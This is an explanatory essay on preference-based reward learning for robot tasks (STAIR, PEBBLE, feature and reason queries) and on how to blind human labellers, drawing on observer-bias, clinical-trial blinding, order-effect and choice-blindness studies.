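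With the feature question, the program also selected different pairs, in which the drives differed in only a few features and so were probably easier to compare. This offers some support for Luan and colleagues' view that people find it easier to compare clips from the same stage, since such clips usually have more in common. But the pilot can't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the extra question.

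The answer about features, like a stage judgement, can stay the same when the reward changes sign. Suppose two drives differ by 1 unit in speed and 2 units in lane position, and the labeller gives speed a weight of 3 and lane position a weight of 1. Speed accounts for 3 points of the difference and lane position for 2, so the answer is speed. The answer is still speed if the weights become −3 and −1, but it changes to lane position if they become 1 and 3.

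| Question | Can the answer change if the reward changes sign? | Can it change if the labeller's priorities change? |
|---|---|---|
| Which clip is better? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this clip good or bad? | Yes | Yes |
| Which feature mattered most? | No | Yes |
| Do the clips share a stage? | No | No |

The table is the author's own and assumes that people judge a feature by the size of its effect. A feature answer shows that speed matters to the labeller, but not whether they like or dislike it.

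### From fixed features to reasons in words

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, extended this idea in a task about gathering mushrooms. People choose the better mushroom, say which one they prefer on each feature, such as colour or size, and describe what mattered for their choice. The program trains the reward model on both kinds of preference:

$$L = (1-\beta)L_{\text{choice}} + \beta L_{\text{feature}}$$

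Here $\beta$ sets how much weight the feature preferences get.

The program also assumes that any feature a person leaves out doesn't matter. Suppose someone prefers a light, green mushroom to a heavy, red one and mentions only the colour. The program swaps the weights and adds an invented answer in which a heavy, green mushroom beats a light, red one. With three features left out, one real answer gives seven invented ones (own calculation). People may forget to mention a feature that matters, and the invented answers then repeat the mistake.

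Peng and colleagues report that their method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from comparisons alone. In their user study, the richer queries did not significantly increase people's effort.

Both methods need a list of features that people can understand, and there is no obvious list for a task like opening a window with a robot arm. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with reasons in ordinary language. In its example, a robot should pick up a large box. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, a reward model can fit every choice using colour alone, and it then fails when the colours are swapped. Adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" makes clear that the choice depends on size.

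A language model turns the reason into a direction in an abstract space where each clip is a point. The program splits each clip into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. In a simplified example, the first coordinate stands for size and the second for colour, with the large red box at (4, 3) and the small blue one at (1, 0). If the reason concerns size, the parts along that direction are 4 and 1, and the remaining parts are 3 and 0. Training makes the difference between 4 and 1 explain the choice. One version of the method also reduces any difference in reward that comes from the remaining parts.

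Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot tasks. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions changed after training, and up to twice the performance on new tasks.

Stages can cause the same confusion as the coloured boxes. If labellers always prefer sliding to reaching, the reward model may learn to give high reward to a closed gripper, because the gripper is closed in every preferred clip. Comparing two clips of sliding avoids this, since the gripper is closed in both. Having labellers give a reason for their preference can also avoid it, even when the clips come from different stages.

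Reasons could also help to interpret Luan and colleagues' Task 1, in which people tended to prefer later clips. "The window is further open" would suggest that the labeller was judging progress, and "the grip is firmer" would suggest they were judging quality.

### Would a stage question save time?

None of these studies compares how stage judgements and comparative queries affect the learned reward, but their timings allow a rough estimate of the effect of having labellers screen pairs by stage before comparing them.

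In the study by White and colleagues, a comparison took about seven seconds. Suppose that a labeller spends five of those seconds watching the clips and recognising the stages, and two choosing the better clip. Half of all pairs come from the same stage. The table shows what one labeller could do in 30 minutes (own calculation).

| Method | Same-stage comparisons | Cross-stage comparisons |
|---|---|---|
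| Compare every pair | 129 | 129 |
| Judge the stage first and skip cross-stage pairs | 150 | 0 |

Screening adds 21 same-stage comparisons but loses 129 cross-stage ones. Even in a task with very many stages, it could increase same-stage comparisons by at most 40%, because the labeller still has to watch every pair. Screening would be worthwhile only if cross-stage answers were almost useless, but at least some of them are needed when the agent can linger in a stage.

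Stage judgements would be a better use of people's time if a program could learn from them and screen new pairs itself, because each answer would then affect many later queries. However, STAIR already selects its pairs without any stage judgements.

To test whether stage judgements help, researchers could randomly assign people to give comparisons alone, comparisons with some of the time spent on stage judgements, or comparisons with a reason. Everyone should have the same total time and set of clips, and the program should use the stage judgements to select later pairs. The researchers should score the trained agents by the task's true reward, because a test on further human answers could favour whichever format those answers used.

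## Whether shuffling hides which algorithm produced the clips

A fair comparison of two methods needs labellers who don't know which method they are judging. In Task 2 of the STAIR study, labellers saw pairs of clips chosen by either STAIR or PEBBLE and judged whether the two clips in each pair came from the same stage. Luan and colleagues shuffled the pairs first so that the labellers "do not know the algorithm that generates the queries". But shuffling changes only the order of the pairs, so it would not remove any clues in the clips about which algorithm chose them.

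### Sequence, position and marks

Keeping labellers from knowing which algorithm produced a clip is called blinding. Besides shuffling the sequence, researchers can randomise which clip comes first within a pair and remove identifying marks.

| Operation | Clue it removes | Reported for Task 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the sequence | Where a pair comes in the session | Yes |
| Randomising the order within a pair | Which kind of clip an algorithm tends to put first | No |
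| Removing marks | File names, captions, step counters, differences in video quality | No |

The order of the clips within a pair could reveal that STAIR chose it. STAIR's distance measure depends on which clip comes first, so a cross-stage pair scores higher if the reach comes before the slide. PEBBLE's disagreement measure gives the same score in either order. If labellers saw the clips in the order the program scored them, STAIR's cross-stage pairs would begin with the earlier stage more often than PEBBLE's (own derivation). Randomising the order within each pair would remove this clue.

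The clips may have had no marks showing which algorithm produced them. Luan and colleagues could have rendered every clip the same way and given the files neutral names, but they don't describe checking for such marks.

### Guessing the source from the answer

Even unmarked clips can reveal which algorithm produced them. Someone who knows that STAIR looks for clips from the same stage can treat a pair that seems to share a stage as a clue that it came from STAIR.

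Suppose that 80% of STAIR's pairs and 40% of PEBBLE's are same-stage, and a labeller sees 50 pairs from each in shuffled order. The labeller guesses "STAIR" for every same-stage pair and "PEBBLE" for the rest.

| | 50 pairs from STAIR | 50 pairs from PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Same stage, so guesses STAIR | 40 right | 20 wrong |
| Different stages, so guesses PEBBLE | 10 wrong | 30 right |

The labeller is right 70 times out of 100. In general, if the shares are $p$ and $q$, with $p$ the larger, this rule is right with probability $\frac12 + \frac{p-q}{2}$ (own derivation). Shuffling therefore hides the source less well when the difference the experiment is trying to find is larger.

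Shuffling still helps a good deal. Suppose the labeller instead saw 25 pairs in a row from one algorithm and knew that they shared a source. About 20 would be same-stage if they came from STAIR and about 10 if they came from PEBBLE. A labeller who guessed STAIR whenever at least 16 pairs were same-stage, and PEBBLE otherwise, would be right about 98% of the time (own calculation). In a shuffled sequence, the labeller has to guess the source of each pair separately and can't combine evidence across pairs.

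### When a correct guess does harm

In the example, the labeller's guess about the source doesn't affect the judgement of the stages, because the labeller makes that judgement first and bases the guess on it.

The labels can still be biased if the labeller recognises the source in some other way, for example because one algorithm's agent moves more smoothly, and lets it influence the judgement. Suppose the two algorithms are equally good at finding same-stage pairs, but 30% of the pairs are borderline. The labeller guesses the source correctly 70% of the time from how the arm moves, and calls a borderline pair "same stage" whenever it seems to come from STAIR. They then give that answer for 70% of STAIR's borderline pairs and 30% of PEBBLE's, which creates a 12-point difference between the algorithms across all pairs (own calculation). If every pair were clear, the same guesses would change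 no answers.

This is a greater worry when the researchers do the labelling, as they did in the STAIR study. They know the hypothesis and want their method to do well. They have probably also seen enough pairs from both algorithms to know what is typical of each. They could favour their method without being dishonest, because a borderline pair has no obvious right answer and a slight bias is enough to decide the label. An outside labeller who has never heard of STAIR might notice that some pairs look more alike than others, but would have no reason to favour them.

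All the clips in Task 1 came from expert policies, so there was no rival algorithm for shuffling to hide. The hypothesis there concerned later clips, and shuffling would not have hidden which clips were later, because anyone can see how far the window is open.

### Do expectations change what observers record?

Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024) report in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* that observers' expectations can affect even a simple count. They sent each student one of two stories at random, describing a flock of pigeons as either close to starving or overfed. All the students then watched the same 62-second video, estimated what share of the flock was feeding, and counted the pecks of two birds of their choice.

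Students who said they expected hungry pigeons counted about 11.4 pecks a minute, and those who said they expected full ones counted about 7.3. The two groups' estimates of the share of birds feeding did not clearly differ. Keaney and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a count seems more objective than an estimate. They think students expecting hungry birds were more likely to pick birds that were feeding.

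The result is weaker than it looks. Of the 81 students, 24 stated an expectation that didn't match the story they had received. When Keaney and colleagues grouped the students by story instead, the difference shrank to 1.6 pecks a minute, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 5.4. The students also stated their expectations after the exercise, so some may have decided that the birds were hungry because they had just counted many pecks.

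Keaney and colleagues also cite a comparison of published experiments in evolutionary biology, which found that experiments without blinding reported effects 27% larger in the expected direction than blinded ones. The two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is also indirect.

### Recognising an anonymous chatbot

Comparisons of chatbots have the same problem. On the website LM Arena, people see two anonymous answers to one prompt and choose the better one. *InterPol* (2026) notes that the answers themselves can reveal which model wrote them.

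The best evidence of such recognition comes from programs. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. It was right more than 90% of the time for nearly every pair of models from different families. Within one family, its best result for a pair was 85.5%, and its accuracy fell to 59.8% when it had to choose among all the models tested in that family, still well above chance.

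Many weak clues can add up to a strong one. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to identify a model from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". The program counts how often each of 94 models gives each answer, then picks the model whose counts fit best. If one model gave a certain answer in 6 of 8 trials and another gave it in 1 of 8, the method's formula counts that answer about 5.5 times as strongly for the first model. A second answer like it raises the factor to about 31 (own calculation). The clues add up because all the answers come from one model, and shuffling prevents this kind of accumulation.

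Recognition can also fail. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) tried to distinguish two versions of the model GLM-5.3 with eight test questions. Refusal style, answer format and self-reported identity did not separate them. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and question, three identical requests did not all produce the same answer.

STAIR and PEBBLE share most of their training procedure, so their clips may be more like answers from two models of one family. These results show that programs, some of them trained on many examples, can identify the source of a text from its content, but they don't show that a person watching two-second clips of a robot arm would recognise the source.

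### How clinical trials check blinding

A researcher can find out whether people recognise which algorithm produced a clip by asking them. Some clinical trials ask patients, or the staff who assess them, to guess whether a patient received the real treatment or a sham. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* points out that knowing which treatment was given can influence both the patient's response and the assessment, yet most trials never measure how well their blinding worked.

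Bang's index is a common summary, calculated separately for each group. When everyone has to guess, it is the share of correct guesses minus the share of incorrect ones. It is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are wrong.

Each group needs its own index value because people may favour one answer. In *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*, the index for participants was 0.46 in the treatment group and −0.44 in the sham group. Participants in both groups tended to think they had received the real treatment, so their guesses were a poor guide to which one they had received. The assessor, whose job is closer to a labeller's than a patient's is, made more correct than incorrect guesses in both groups, with values of 0.48 and 0.46.

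In the invented example, the index is 0.60 for STAIR's pairs and 0.20 for PEBBLE's. Whether 0.20 counts as failed blinding depends on the cut-off. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, classifies values of 0.2 and above as unblinded. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, counts values up to 0.30 as successful blinding. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia*, a review of cannabinoid trials, finds no established method for asking the question or analysing the answers.

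A high index also doesn't prove that blinding failed. The acupuncture study uses "unblinded" to mean more correct guesses, not necessarily broken blinding. A patient whose pain disappears may guess "real treatment" because the treatment worked. Likewise, the labeller in the example gets an index of 0.60 on STAIR's pairs just by judging the stages correctly.

Asking for the reason behind a guess can help separate these cases. Boulind, Avery and colleagues (2011), in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, had surgical patients guess their treatment within a day of surgery and again when they left hospital. Those who answered "don't know" then had to guess anyway, and the researchers recorded everyone's reasons. *Dual-Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* also asked for guesses and reasons at two points, but offered no "uncertain" option.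 In a labelling study, "both clips show the arm pulling" would be a harmless reason for guessing STAIR, while "this arm always moves like that" would be a warning.

### First or second clip

A labeller who doesn't know the source can still answer differently when the order changes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which collected human judgements of chatbot answers, found that people's preference rates for the two answer positions differed by 5.1%. This may be because the answer people read later makes a stronger impression.

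A simple way to include such a bias in the Bradley-Terry formula is to add a constant $b$. If $d$ is the second clip's partial return minus the first's, the chance that the labeller picks the second becomes

$$P(\text{second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}$$

With $b = 0.1$, a labeller picks the second of two equally good clips 52.5% of the time. If the second clip is better by 2, the bias raises its chance of being picked from 88% to 89% (own calculation). A bias this small therefore matters mostly when the clips are of similar quality, and selecting clips that are near each other in the task may produce more such pairs.

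Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, developed a comparison model that estimates the influence of irrelevant factors such as an item's position on the screen. It produced more accurate rankings from online workers' answers than earlier models did. Researchers can also cancel position bias by showing every pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) showed people 15 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how many pairs showed a bias for each person.

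A clip's position in its pair is unlikely to explain why labellers preferred later clips in Task 1. Luan and colleagues formed those pairs at random, so the later clip should have been in the first position about as often as the second.

Order can also affect how well people notice a difference. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) combined experiments in which people compared two things presented one after the other, such as two durations or two levels of brightness. One stayed constant throughout the experiment. People generally needed a smaller difference to answer correctly when the constant one came first. This effect is separate from the time-order error, which *Duration discrimination* describes as a tendency to over- or underestimate one of two things depending on their order.

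Order shouldn't matter for the stage question, because whether two clips share a stage doesn't depend on which comes first. But it could still affect people's answers if they watch the clips one after the other. A reach followed by a slide may look like one continuous action, while a slide followed by a reach may look like a new start. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Carry-over from earlier queries

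One explanation that Ellinghaus and colleagues discuss is that people don't compare the second item with the first alone. They compare it with a running reference that also contains traces of earlier trials:

$$I_n = g\,I_{n-1} + (1-g)\,X_{1,n}$$

Here $X_{1,n}$ is the impression the first item makes in trial $n$, $I_{n-1}$ is the reference left over from the previous trial, and $g$ sets how much of that reference remains.

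Earlier clips can reverse a labeller's answer about the same pair. As an invented example, suppose $g$ is 0.25, the first clip has a quality of 6 and the second has a quality of 5.8. If the old reference is 6, the new one is also 6, and the labeller correctly prefers the first clip. If earlier clips were poor and left a reference of 4, the new one is 5.5, and the labeller prefers the second.

Carry-over can also work by contrast. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one person who scored texts for subjectivity reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones lower than they otherwise might have. A labeller who has just seen ten pairs of nearly identical clips could similarly become stricter about what counts as the same stage.

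Shuffling is useful here whether or not it hides which algorithm produced the clips. If the labeller judged all of STAIR's pairs first, a stricter standard would apply mainly to STAIR. In a shuffled sequence, pairs from both algorithms follow the same mix of earlier pairs on average. A single shuffled order can still favour one algorithm by chance, so each labeller should get a different order. The Estonian study did this, but reports that the differences in context may partly explain why people's scores differed.

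### Choices that people didn't notice had changed

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, they saw the answer they had selected on a new page, with a request to justify it. In four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labelled it as their choice.

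People explicitly objected in 9% of the 200 swapped trials, so by this measure 91% of the swaps went unnoticed (95% interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 people, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice and so may have remembered something of it. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in the final questionnaire.

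Wu randomised the answers' positions in each trial and made the swap only after the person had chosen, so the result isn't evidence about order. The experiment didn't compare people's choices on the same pair in both orders, or test whether earlier pairs influenced later ones. It also doesn't show that 91% of choices were arbitrary, because someone can have a good reason for choosing an answer and still fail to notice, a moment later, that a different text is on the screen. Ordinary labelling doesn't replace people's choices in this way.

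The experiment does bear on how far to trust people's explanations. Wu also describes an older study by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody named position as a reason. So a labeller who sincerely reports ignoring the source or order of the clips may be wrong. Showing the same pair in both orders tests directly whether order affects the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues list this among their checks on whether an answer reflects a real preference.

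### A stronger protocol

A repeat of Task 2 should use outside labellers who know the robot task but have not heard of the algorithms or the hypothesis. A program should render all the clips the same way, give them neutral file names, and show each labeller a different shuffled sequence. Half of the labellers should see each pair in one order and half in the other, so that the researchers can check whether the share of "same stage" answers depends on the order.

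The researchers should ask which program chose each pair only after all the stage judgements, because the question reveals the hypothesis. They could explain that one program tried to match stages and another did not, then show some of the pairs again and ask about each. As in the surgical trial, people who answer "don't know" should then guess, and everyone should give a reason.

If people correctly guess which algorithm produced a clip 70% of the time, a study needs about 50 independent guesses for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from pure guessing. If they are right 55% of the time, it needs nearly 800 (own calculation). A small study that finds no recognition therefore can't rule out a modest ability to recognise the algorithm.

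Comparing the algorithms separately among pairs that people attributed to STAIR and pairs that they attributed to PEBBLE can hide a real effect. In the invented example, the labeller guesses "STAIR" for exactly the same-stage pairs, so the share of same-stage pairs is 100% for both algorithms in the first group and 0% for both in the second. This comparison would therefore miss the true 40-point difference between the algorithms.

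It would be better to get the guesses from a separate group of people, who would see some labelled examples from each algorithm and then guess the source of new clips shown one at a time. A single clip can't show whether a pair shares a stage, so a correct guess has to come from something else, such as how the arm moves. The researchers could then look at the pairs whose clips nobody could identify. If STAIR still has a clear lead among those pairs, this kind of recognition probably doesn't explain it. A larger lead among the easily recognised pairs would be harder to interpret, since those pairs may also differ in other ways.

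To measure the effect of belief itself, the researchers could show everyone the same pairs, telling a random half of the participants that a program had matched the stages and the other half that the pairs were random. They should compare the groups by what participants were told, not by what participants later say they believed, because the pigeon study shows how much those two comparisons can differ. This would estimate how many percentage points a belief about the source can add to the share of "same stage" answers, and the researchers could compare that estimate with STAIR's lead over PEBBLE.
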